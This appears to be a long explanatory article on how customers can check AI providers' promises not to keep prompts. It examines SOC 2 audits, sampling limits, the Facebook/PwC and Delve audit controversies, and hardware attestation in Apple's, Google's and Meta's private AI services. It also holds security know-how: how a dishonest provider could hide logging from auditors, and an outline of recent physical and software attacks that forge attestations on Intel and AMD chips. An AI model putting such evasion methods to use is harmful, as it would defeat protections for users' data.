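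The next thing to check is the report's scope, meaning the products, the locations and which of the five categories it covers. The rules on disposing of data are mainly in the confidentiality and privacy categories, so a provider could get a clean report covering only security while keeping every prompt forever, as long as it stored them securely.

The dates of an audit also matter, because a Type 2 report covers a fixed period that may have ended months before a customer reads it. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which move monitored text into the customer's own storage, entered public beta in November 2026, so a bank can't use a report for the year to June 2026 to check whether that transfer leaves copies behind.

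Many SOC 2 criteria measure a company against its own objectives, so a provider that promises to delete prompts immediately and one that promises to delete them after two years could both pass. The AICPA also lists "points of focus" for each criterion, considerations that may be relevant. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a company's controls don't have to address every one. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls meet the criterion overall.

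The most informative part of a Type 2 report is usually the table of tests. For each control, it lists what the auditor did and found, and the verbs show what kind of test it was. "Inquired of management" means the auditor asked managers about the control. "Inspected the configuration" means the auditor looked at a setting, or sometimes at a screenshot of one. An auditor can also repeat a procedure independently, for instance by picking records that should have been deleted and searching for them. Such a search is stronger evidence that a provider keeps a deletion promise than interviews are.

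*Exceptions* are cases where a test found that a control hadn't worked. They may alarm readers, but they also show that the auditor was checking. Mondaq's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting*, which discusses a 2024 study of such reports, describes several exceptions in reviews of who has access to a system. Some companies hadn't done the review, some had no record of it, and in some cases employees had reviewed their own access. An auditor can still give a favourable opinion if the exceptions are minor overall. A customer who cares mainly about a promise that no employee can read prompts should look up the results for that control, because an exception there could matter a great deal to them even if it barely affected the overall opinion.

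A company may also exclude a supplier's controls from its audit report and state only what it expects the supplier to do, which accountants call the carve-out method. Cursor, for example, has ten outside companies that receive customers' code, and a report could exclude the controls of all ten. A report on an app might cover the app's own servers thoroughly but leave out the company that runs the model. Reports usually also list things the customer has to do, such as turning on a setting, without which the controls may not work as described.

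### No common criteria for AI yet

The current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, with points of focus revised in 2022, according to Tevora. The criteria can cover an AI provider's servers, but they include no agreed set of tests for prompts, safety classifiers or prompt caches, so each provider and its auditor decide which controls matter. Two providers could both receive clean reports even if one's auditor traced deletion through every cache and the other's only read the deletion policy.

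AICPA's *Audit & Assurance* lists a proposed update to the SOC 2 criteria, dated 28 October 2026. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data and automated decisions. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors may adopt them earlier.

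Umesh's list doesn't include how long a provider keeps prompts or whether its misuse monitoring covers every request. The general rules on confidentiality and privacy could still cover retention. The AI additions are points of focus, so unless the AICPA changes how those work, a company won't necessarily need a control for each one. "Model monitoring" could also mean either watching a model for errors or watching customers for misuse.

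In November, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (isaacobannon, 2026) reported a second proposal, which would update the criteria for how a company describes its system in the report. These criteria matter because the description determines what the auditor's opinion covers. A requirement to describe each place where a prompt can persist would help ZDR customers more than most new points of focus.

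The AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a separate certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Business risk is broad, so a customer would still need to find out whether a given review tested data retention.

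### OpenAI's published list of audits

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists the company's audits and certificates, and does fairly well on the early steps of this reading order. The SOC 2 examination was Type 2, so it tested how controls operated over time. It covered the API, where OpenAI offers ZDR, and included the confidentiality and privacy categories, which gave the auditor good reason to look at how OpenAI disposes of data.

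The public page doesn't show whether the auditor tested retention. It doesn't name the auditor, give the audit period, or describe any tests or exceptions. It mentions "enhanced data retention controls" for businesses, but doesn't say that an auditor examined them. OpenAI directs readers to its trust portal for more about its controls. A ZDR customer should ask for the full report and search it for the specific retention promise, because a general reference to confidentiality could be based only on tests of encryption and passwords.

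The SOC 2 examination that OpenAI lists omits one category, processing integrity, which covers whether a system's processing is complete and accurate. The omission may not matter to customers worried about secret logging. But processing integrity is probably the category most relevant to the opposite worry, that some requests escape monitoring, so the examination seems to offer little to people who rely on OpenAI to catch misuse.

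The products covered also differ from one line to the next:

| Item on OpenAI's list | Products it covers | Who did the checking |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | API and ChatGPT business products | An independent auditor |
| ISO 27001 and 27701 | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu | A certification body |
| ISO 42001 | Consumer and business products and models | A certification body |
| CSA STAR Level 1 | ChatGPT business products and the API | OpenAI itself |

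ISO 27701 extends the ISO security standard to personal data. The ISO lines don't list ChatGPT Business, although the SOC 2 line appears to include it. OpenAI tells individual users they can delete conversations when they choose, but the only line that covers these users is ISO 42001, which concerns how the company manages AI. The last row is easy to misread because OpenAI says its products have "been evaluated by" a registry belonging to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, but the accompanying badge reads "Level One Self-Assessment".

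### A VPN audit that looked for logs

Mullvad's 2023 audit checked for data retention much more directly. The company hired the Dutch firm Radically Open Security to examine its servers and published the results. The reviewers had full administrative access to two servers that ran entirely from working memory. They reported no leakage or logging of customers' data, but listed security weaknesses for Mullvad to fix.

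On this one promise, that is better evidence than OpenAI's longer list of certificates. Mullvad had set up the two machines as it would set up servers for customers, but no customers had ever used them. The audit is therefore strong evidence about what Mullvad's standard software does when installed as intended, but weaker evidence about the servers that were carrying customers' traffic that summer, because an engineer could have changed one of them to investigate a fault. Mullvad was open about this, and testing on unused machines meant the reviewers couldn't see any real customer's traffic.

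NordVPN reported that, for its reviews, Deloitte's staff interviewed employees and inspected servers and their configuration, which gives the auditor a closer look at the working system. But only people with a NordVPN account can read the full reports, so prospective customers see mainly the company's summary.

### What a sample of 25 servers can find

A provider may run thousands of servers, and an auditor can't usually inspect all of them. Suppose that a share *p* of them wrongly keep logs, and that the auditor picks *n* at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on a good server. For a large group of servers, the chance of finding at least one bad one is

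P(find at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of servers keep logs incorrectly, an auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of missing the problem.

| Share of servers that wrongly keep logs | Chance that 25 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 299 |
| 5% | 72% | 59 |
| 10% | 93% | 29 |

By the same formula, if 11.3% of servers were bad, a sample of 25 would still miss them all 5% of the time. An auditor who finds 25 clean servers can therefore be 95% confident only that no more than about a ninth of the group is bad. That is adequate for many purposes, but it is much weaker than a no-logging company's claim that no server keeps logs.

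Real systems can be easier or harder to check than the formula implies. If one program configures every server identically, a mistake in it affects all of them, so inspecting one server could reveal it. Mullvad's audit relied on this uniformity. But logs often end up on a central machine, as UFO VPN's did. If one machine among 10,000 holds everybody's logs, a random sample of 25 has a 0.25% chance of including it. An auditor would do better to trace where one server sends its data.

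An audit can also miss short-lived changes. If an engineer turned on detailed logging for three days to find a fault, an auditor who inspected the server on one random day that year would have less than a 1% chance of seeing it. A Type 2 auditor can check the records of software changes for the whole audit period, but this change will appear there only if the company recorded it.

These calculations all assume that bad servers are as likely to be sampled as good ones and that they look bad when inspected. Those assumptions are reasonable for accidents but fail if the company is hiding something, because the people who know which servers keep logs can also influence what the auditor sees. They might leave those servers off the list or turn logging off for the visit. Half the servers could then be bad and the auditor would still have almost no chance of finding one, even with a larger sample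 from the same list. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, passed emissions tests for years because their software detected test conditions and cut pollution only during the test.

As a partial defence, auditors are supposed to check that the lists and reports a company supplies, which they call "information provided by the entity", are complete and accurate. Mondaq reports that the 2024 study was the first in its series to record exceptions of this type. An auditor could, for example, compare a provider's list of servers with the bills from its data centres. The provider would then have to falsify both, which is harder but still possible.

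### PwC's assessment of Facebook

Facebook's privacy assessments show how an auditor can reach a favourable conclusion without anyone tampering with a sample. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to run a privacy programme and hire an independent professional to assess it every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that for the two years to February 2017 the company's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to provide reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

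In December 2015, during that period, the Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, was using data taken from Facebook. A researcher had used a personality quiz app to collect information about the people who took the quiz and their friends, and had passed it on. Facebook removed the app, demanded that everyone involved delete the data, and accepted their written assurances that they had. In March 2018, former insiders and journalists reported that copies still existed, and Facebook later estimated that the data could have concerned up to 87 million people. PwC's favourable report became public in April 2018, in heavily redacted form.

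The redacted version doesn't show why the episode left PwC's conclusion unchanged. Facebook may not have told PwC about it, which would reflect badly on Facebook, or PwC may have known and decided that it didn't undermine the controls it was testing, which would reflect badly on PwC. In either case, the outcome was partly due to the structure of the assessment, in which Facebook designed the programme and listed its controls, and PwC tested whether Facebook followed them. A company can follow its procedure for dealing with app developers perfectly while data that has already left its servers continues to circulate.

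The FTC changed the arrangement in its 2019 settlement with Facebook, which also included a $5 billion penalty. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and must not rely primarily on what Facebook's management asserts. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor. These terms indicate what the FTC thought was too weak before. An AI provider's customers can't impose such terms, but they can check how many of the tests in an audit report consist of asking management.

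### Delve's near-identical reports

PwC at least did its own assessment. In 2026, former customers accused the startup Delve of helping to produce SOC 2 reports with hardly any independent examination. Delve sold software that prepares companies for audits, and it promised to finish in days a process that often takes months. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) puts its valuation at $300 million.

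*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published anonymously in March, described how Delve's customers could click through forms already filled in with security incidents, a risk assessment and minutes of board meetings that had never happened. Delve's platform offered a public "trust page" listing a customer's security measures before the customer had done any work. These included data recovery exercises that the author's company never carried out. The article alleges that Delve also wrote the auditors' conclusions, which firms abroad then signed with little or no checking. If so, this would break the basic rule that whoever sets up the controls can't also vouch for them.

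The author's account is detailed and frank about their own company's part. Delve's price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, with an ISO 27001 certification and a penetration test included. The company knew the ready-made policies were inaccurate but adopted them because it had no time to rewrite them.

*Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, an article by WeMoral, a company that sells whistleblowing software, summarises the figures from leaked reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 used the same text apart from details such as the client's name and logo. All 259 Type 2 reports had identical auditor's conclusions.

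Some of that similarity is innocent, because auditors' opinions follow standard wording and companies with similar cloud software often have similar controls. Other details are much harder to explain. According to WeMoral, the 259 Type 2 reports shared a sentence about security incidents with the same word missing, and used the same string of random letters as test data. WeMoral also alleges that auditors' conclusions existed before clients had supplied any evidence, which would mean that the tests made no difference to the result.

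Delve denied it, saying that "final reports and opinions are issued solely by independent, licensed auditors, not Delve" and that its templates were not pre-filled evidence. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, wrote that an attacker had bought the service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context. He added that every company in the field uses policy templates.

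Kaushik conceded more in the reply than its title suggests. He described the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own audit tracker, which supports its authenticity. He apologised for falling short of the company's standards and announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free re-audits to all active customers and halting any automation that interacted with audits. He didn't address the identical conclusions. The documents could have been stolen from Delve and still show what its critics say they show.

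Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, dropped the company. According to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*, LiteLLM, whose AI gateway millions of developers use, cut ties after a malware incident of its own and said it would redo its security certifications with a different platform and an independent auditor. Those certifications matter to AI customers because a gateway can see every prompt it forwards. In April, a plaintiff suing Mercor, a company that hires gig workers to train AI, over a data breach also sued Delve and a software company whose compliance Delve had certified.

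As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether Delve fabricated evidence or whether the auditors failed to do their work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

The accounting profession responded without waiting for a ruling. American accounting firms have other accountants review samples of their work, in a process called peer review. In May 2026, the AICPA told those reviewers to learn more about the software platforms and vendors that a firm uses for SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports the AICPA's warning that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. The Delve allegations show why, since any one of the 494 reports might have looked normal to the customer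 who received it, and the repetition became visible only when somebody compared them.

### What good audits still achieve

A competent auditor can find most of the ways a provider might keep prompts by mistake. A deletion program may have stopped running, a backup may be kept longer than the policy allows, or a former employee may still have access. Most of the exceptions in published studies of SOC reports are ordinary failures like these, which the company itself may not have known about. If a provider is trying to keep its promise, an audit makes it more likely that the promise is true.

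Audits also make claims more specific. An auditor can't test "We take privacy seriously", so management has to write down which product the claim covers, what data the company deletes and when. A customer can compare that statement with the contract. If the statement turns out to be false, it is much easier to use against the company than a slogan on a website.

A dishonest provider is a harder case, but an audit can still make lying more difficult. To hide a database from a thorough auditor, a company may need several engineers to give matching false answers and keep the database out of network diagrams, access lists and bills. It also has to repeat this every year. Each extra person who knows might report it. An auditor who accepts screenshots and a prepared list creates almost none of these difficulties, so the tests in a report deserve more attention than the name of the firm that signed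 it.

The most useful report on a ZDR promise would be a Type 2 or reasonable-assurance report in which management states the promise in full. The auditor would choose live servers to examine, trace where prompts went and search for prompts that should no longer exist. The report would also cover the cloud companies and other suppliers that handled the text. It still couldn't cover software that the provider installed after the auditor left.

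## How hardware can prove what software a server is running

An audit goes out of date when the provider installs new software. Some servers can identify their software each time a customer connects, in a form that the provider can't simply make up. These servers rely on trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected parts of processors. Apple uses TEEs in its Private Cloud Compute.

### From encrypted memory to a signed statement

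Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide last updated in October 2026, describes such a service in detail. Meta uses it for AI features that read WhatsApp messages, such as summaries of unread chats. The AI runs in a *confidential virtual machine*, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system inside one of Meta's servers. The server's AMD processor encrypts this machine's memory and never gives the keys to software outside the virtual machine. An engineer who controlled the rest of the server and copied that memory would get scrambled data.

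Even with encryption, the software inside the virtual machine could send messages anywhere, so the processor also identifies that software. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of its firmware, the core of its operating system and its start-up files. Changing even one character in them would change this hash, which engineers call a *measurement*. Each layer of software then checks the next layer's hash before loading it, up to the program that handles messages.

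The processor puts the measurement in a report and signs it, and this signed report is called an attestation. The processor derives the signing key from a secret unique to that chip and from the version numbers of its firmware. AMD issues a certificate for the key, and a phone can check that certificate against AMD's root key, which Meta builds into the WhatsApp app. The phone can then confirm that the report came from a genuine AMD processor without taking Meta's word for it.

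The phone then compares the software's fingerprint with a transparency log, a public list of software versions that nobody is supposed to be able to alter except by adding to it. Cloudflare runs Meta's log and signs each fingerprint that Meta submits. The phone sends the user's messages only if all of these checks succeed:

- AMD's keys vouch for the signature, and the chip's firmware is recent enough.
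- The report contains a random number that the phone has just sent, so it can't be an old report.
- The report contains the public key that the server is using for this connection. The virtual machine generated the matching private key, so nothing outside it can decrypt the messages.
- Each program's fingerprint has a current signature from Cloudflare and isn't on Meta's list of withdrawn versions.

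Similarly, Apple's devices encrypt the key to a request only for servers whose measurements match a release in Apple's public log.

### Including the graphics chip

Large models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), so a TEE that covered only the main processor would leave prompts exposed on the GPU. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have their own TEEs. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes how software checks one. The GPU creates a signing key when it starts, and a permanent identity key inside the chip certifies it. The software sends the GPU a random number and gets back a signed report. It then checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates are no longer valid, and compares the report's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

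In Meta's system, the confidential virtual machine does this check and shuts down if the GPU fails. The phone doesn't need to repeat the check, because it has already verified the software that does it. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines the CPU and GPU attestations more directly. It adds the GPU's attestation to the data that an Intel processor signs, so whoever checks the result gets a single statement covering both chips.

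The processor and GPU encrypt the data that passes between them. But the Hopper GPUs that Meta's guide describes don't encrypt their own memory or the links between GPUs that share a model. Meta argues that the chip's packaging and the speed of these connections make them hard to tap. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links.

### One request from phone to model

Suppose a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of a group chat. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that a real WhatsApp user is asking but not which one. It contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the phone's IP address. Meta's gateway checks the credential and chooses a server without receiving the user's identity. The server sends its attestation, and the phone runs its checks. The phone sends the messages only after those checks pass, over an encrypted connection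 that ends inside the virtual machine.

A program there called the orchestrator reads the messages and passes them over another attested connection to the program that runs the model. The summary returns to the phone encrypted. The orchestrator doesn't write the messages to storage, and Meta has turned off lasting prompt caching. If the user asks a follow-up question, the phone has to send the earlier conversation again.

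Some features use a more direct route once the gateway has chosen a server this way. Meta may then see the user's IP address, but not the messages.

### What a valid attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that a genuine chip with a known firmware version loaded software with a particular fingerprint, and that this software holds the key to the connection. It doesn't prove that the software is harmless. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a correctly constructed program does what it is told. A program written to save every prompt will therefore save them, and the attestation will still be valid.

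Even the proof of identity depends on the fingerprint covering everything that affects how the software behaves. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports that its pre-launch audit of Meta's system found that the server loaded some configuration files after taking the fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used those files to run extra code that copied every message to another server, while phones still received a valid attestation. The attestation reports also lacked a fresh random number at the time of the audit, so someone who broke into one server once could have reused its attestation indefinitely.

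Meta fixed both problems. The auditors found 28 issues in total, eight of them severe. Meta fully resolved 16, partly resolved four, and gave reasons for not fixing the other eight, which were minor. The summary in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) includes a less serious finding that the user's device could log sensitive data from the AI feature, a problem that server attestation could not reveal.

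Users also depend on the software that checks the servers, which Meta and Apple each write for their own systems. An app that skipped the checks could look the same to its user. Researchers can examine an app on their own phones, though, which is easier than investigating a server in a locked building.

### From known software to "nothing is logged"

An attestation can support a no-logging promise only if someone has read the software it identifies, and most users never will. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe *property attestation*, in which the person checking wants to know whether a system has some property and relies on a trusted authority to say which fingerprints belong to systems that have it. Their examples concern models and training data. If the property were "keeps no prompts", the authority would need to have studied the code closely enough to know.

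A researcher who reads source code also needs to know that it produced the program on the server. With a *reproducible build*, anyone can compile the published source and get an identical program with the same fingerprint. Otherwise, researchers have to read the program's machine instructions, which are much harder to follow. Trail of Bits reported that Meta had made progress toward full reproducibility but that it remained challenging.

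The software must also have no way to send prompts out, but engineers need some information from a server to keep it working. Apple left out general-purpose logging and lets only specified, reviewed logs and measurements leave. Meta's programs write unfiltered logs to files that stay inside the virtual machine, and a filter exports only messages that match approved patterns. The filter's rules are part of the measured software, so Meta can't loosen them without changing the fingerprint. Logs can leave unfiltered only between the virtual machine's launch and the creation of its connection key. Users can't send it anything before the key exists, and it can't return to that state afterwards.

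Some features can also send data outside the protected environment. Private Processing can search the web, for example, which requires sending a query of some kind to a search engine. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) warn in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that protecting the model doesn't automatically protect the tools, memory services and other agents that an AI agent uses. A customer could have a valid attestation for the model even if a document tool the model called kept a copy of the customer's file.

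Administrators could also leak data. Apple's servers have no interactive debugging and no remote shell, the tool engineers normally use to log in and type commands. Meta has also disabled remote login, replacing it with a small set of diagnostic commands and limiting how often staff can use some of them.

Finally, the provider must not be able to send a chosen person's requests to a special server. Otherwise, it could run thousands of clean machines and one compromised machine for a journalist it wanted to watch. Apple and Meta hide the user's identity from the system that assigns servers. Apple devices also encrypt each request for only a few servers, so one compromised server could read only a small share of requests.

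None of these conditions rules out monitoring, so a prompt can still trigger a safety filter on an attested server that stores nothing. Google's version of this technology passes each answer through what it calls AI Safety Modules, which check that the answer fits Google's policies and contains no copyrighted content. Meta's log has an entry for the thresholds used in "integrity checks", and Meta says it disguises the traffic to any classifiers so that Meta itself can't work out their verdicts from outside.

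Suppose Meta decided to save messages after all. If it only edited the program, the fingerprint would change and phones would not connect. If it also submitted the new fingerprint to Cloudflare, phones would connect, but the new version would appear in the log, and Meta has committed to releasing the programs behind such entries to researchers. A researcher would then have to notice what had changed. This could take a while, since Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a new version, and Meta can hold one back for about as long when it contains another company's unpublished security fixes. A company could still log messages secretly for a time, but unlike on an ordinary cloud server, doing so would leave evidence that it couldn't easily withdraw.

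### How Apple, Google and Meta compare

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's servers | Google's Private AI Compute, November 2025 | Meta's Private Processing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Apple | AMD and Google | AMD and NVIDIA |
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device | Google's internal systems | The user's phone |
| What outsiders can inspect | Every production version of the software, and part of its source code | Fingerprints of the software | The software, for eligible researchers, but not the models or system prompts |
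| Operational data that can leave | Specified logs and measurements | Only types of data that a policy allows | Approved log messages, counters and diagnostics |
| Administrator access | No remote shell | No access to user data, even in emergencies | No remote login |
| Protection against steering | Outside relay, anonymous credentials, few servers per request | Outside relay, anonymous tokens | Outside relay for choosing a server, anonymous credentials |

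Google's design requires users to place the most trust in the company running it. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for Google in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). The reviewers found that the phone doesn't itself check an attestation of the server's software. It trusts a public key built into Google's software, and Google's own systems let a server use the matching private key only after checking the server's attestation. The reviewers concluded that this gives users strong protection from a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still decide to expose users' data.

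They considered this unavoidable, because Google designs the AI chips and whoever designs a chip could build in a way to copy data. That explains why users have to trust Google's hardware, but not why phones shouldn't check the software themselves, as Apple's devices do even though Apple also designs its own chips. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) lists letting outsiders inspect the attestations as a plan for later releases. At that stage, Google published its programs' fingerprints in a ledger but not the programs, so an outsider could see that the software had changed but not how.

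The NCC Group team also found that, under particular conditions, the timing of traffic through Google's relay might reveal who had sent a request. The team rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from its many users would obscure the signal. The team's 100 person-days of work didn't cover the phone apps or the underlying AMD-based platform.

Meta relies on more outside companies. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a second outside review of Meta's system, describes the same division of work, with Cloudflare keeping the log and Fastly running the relay. But Meta acknowledges in a footnote to its guide that Cloudflare's log is a "simple log" and not a Merkle tree, which combines all the entries into one fingerprint so that anyone can detect later changes to old entries. Users therefore have to trust Cloudflare more than they would with a Merkle tree. They also can't inspect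 the models or the system prompts (Meta's standing instructions to the model), although the log records fingerprints of both.

Apple gives outsiders the most to examine. It publishes the software and provides tools for running a simulated server on a Mac. Attestation can't rule out tampering with the hardware before it reached the data centre, so Apple also takes high-resolution images of components before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks on arrival. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) includes Ernst & Young's opinion on Apple's controls for preparing these servers, covering security, processing integrity and confidentiality.

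Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that in June 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chips. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation has to rely on at least two independent chip makers, so one dishonest or careless maker shouldn't be enough to defeat it. Apple devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the machines that host the virtual machines. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so early users of the preview didn't have all of them.

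Smaller companies can offer attested services without designing chips, because Google and Microsoft rent out cloud machines with the necessary features. But it still matters who administers those machines. Schambach and colleagues, from TU Dresden, the software company Scontain and the cloud company STACKIT, point out that many services run on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers. A Kubernetes administrator can often open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine, where memory encryption doesn't protect data from them. The team's platform, ENCLAVEX, gives decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and it blocks administrators from copying the application's memory. Customers can check the service that releases the keys, because it also runs in a TEE. The team says it will publish the source code of the component that measures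 applications.

### Whether the leading labs offer it

Meta has come closest to offering it to the public with a main model. In May 2026, Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* reported that Incognito Chat would run on Private Processing. According to heise online's *WhatsApp introduces "Incognito Chat" for private Meta AI conversations*, the feature uses Muse Spark, then Meta's new flagship model, whereas earlier private features had used smaller models. Google runs Gemini models on Private AI Compute, but for features on users' devices, and as of November 2025 Google itself checked the attestations.

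Businesses that buy access to models through an API have fewer options. OpenAI's Private Inference was still a pilot with a small group of customers in late November 2026. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced an attested version of Claude, though it has published a white paper on how to design one. The paper sets out principles for a service that protects both the customer's data and the model. It covers two options for AI chips, which are using chips with built-in protection or extending the main processor's TEE to cover chips without it. It also covers loading the model securely, building the software, and the risks the system would introduce. Customers can't use a design paper to check a server, so for now those using Claude's API have to rely on Anthropic's contracts and audits.

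### What it costs in speed

Measurements from 2026 disagree widely:

| Hardware and software | Loss of output speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| One NVIDIA B200, adapted software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, adapted software | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, adapted software | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
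| One NVIDIA H200, 64 requests at a time | 35% | Schambach and colleagues |
| One H200, one request at a time | 63% | Schambach and colleagues |

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off, and traced where the time went. The GPU's calculations were almost as fast as before. The delay came mainly from communication, because the processor has to encrypt each command it sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds. For each step, in which the model produces the next token of every answer it is working on,

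extra time ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

One widely used program, vLLM, sends about 185 commands per step, so the formula predicts a delay of about 2.2 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid measured a delay of 2.28 milliseconds, which lengthened the step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Bundling the commands removes most of the delay. In a simplified test, a step with protection took 2.41 times as long when the processor sent commands one by one, but 1.04 times as long when it bundled them.

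The 34–39% loss had a related cause. Standard software copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next step, but with protection on, the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. A software patch fixed this. With several GPUs, some loss remains because the links between them are encrypted too. On eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and a few per cent for answers of 2,048.

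Schambach and colleagues' much larger losses don't necessarily contradict this. They used an older generation of GPU, different software and a small model. A small model finishes each step quickly, so any fixed delay is a bigger share of the total time. Their losses shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once, as you would expect if much of the delay was fixed. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they didn't measure the time needed for attestation or starting a virtual machine. The 1–3% figure is best read as what a well-tuned service can achieve once it is running.

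### Why most AI services don't offer attestation

A slowdown of 1–3% would hardly be an obstacle. But a provider that turned the protection on without adapting its software could lose a third of its output and need 50% more GPUs to serve the same customers. It would also have to give up some things that make ordinary services cheap to run. Meta gave up lasting prompt caches and had to build new tools to find faults without logging in to the servers. It usually releases a new version of the underlying virtual machine every week, and each version has to go into the log and an archive for researchers.

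Publishing the software is another hurdle. Apple noted in 2024 that cloud AI companies often treat the details of what they run as proprietary. A provider that competes on how efficiently it serves its models may not want outsiders studying how it does so. Once it has published the software and given up administrator access, it also can't quietly make an exception for an urgent investigation.

Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% said their organisations already used confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting or testing it. The survey covered far more than AI inference, so the share of AI services with attestation is probably lower. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts ranked confidential computing fourth among priorities for AI security, partly because it can protect a company's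 models from theft. That gives providers a reason to adopt the hardware, but they could use it to protect their models without letting customers verify anything.

There is no practical way yet to get the same privacy without trusting a chip maker. *Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate on data it can't read, and *secure multi-party computation* splits the work among several parties so that none of them sees the data alone. Forough and colleagues estimate that these methods take 100 to 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary methods, which makes them too slow for a chatbot based on a large model. Anyone who wants a verifiably private answer from such a model therefore depends on chips from companies like AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. Researchers have published physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's protections.

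## Attacks on secure server hardware, and what they leave standing

A customer who relies on an attestation assumes that the chip signs only true reports and that nobody outside the protected virtual machine can read its memory. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers showed that both assumptions can fail on current server processors from Intel and AMD. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists earlier attacks on these technologies, published in 2023, 2024 and 2025, including one that extracted the weights of AI models. The newer attacks matter more because they work on recent chips and are cheap or need no equipment.

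### What researchers have broken

The first two attacks in this table require someone to open the server. The other three are software attacks, though Mior also uses an add-on card.

| Attack | Team | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the team read or forged | Chip makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and so forged reports; keys inside an AMD virtual machine | Both call it out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
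| DDRop, September 2026 | KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham, Google | One short physical visit, plus control of the hypervisor and BIOS | $159 in parts | Memory of an Intel virtual machine; forged Intel reports | Team told both before publishing |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | ETH Zurich | Software control of the server | None | Memory of an AMD virtual machine; forged AMD reports | AMD issued a fix |
| Mior, November 2026 | ETH Zurich | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | A graphics card or similar device | Memory of an AMD virtual machine; forged AMD reports | Firmware dated August; update for server makers planned for December |
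| Skyfall, November 2026 | ETH Zurich, Google | Control of the hypervisor | None reported | Saved processor data and a disk-encryption key | Chip update dated August; update for server makers planned for November |

The hypervisor is the software that divides a server into virtual machines, and the BIOS is the firmware that starts the server. According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the cloud company typically provides and operates both. The person best placed to carry out the attack therefore works for the company that runs the server. "Software-only" doesn't mean that anyone on the internet could do it.

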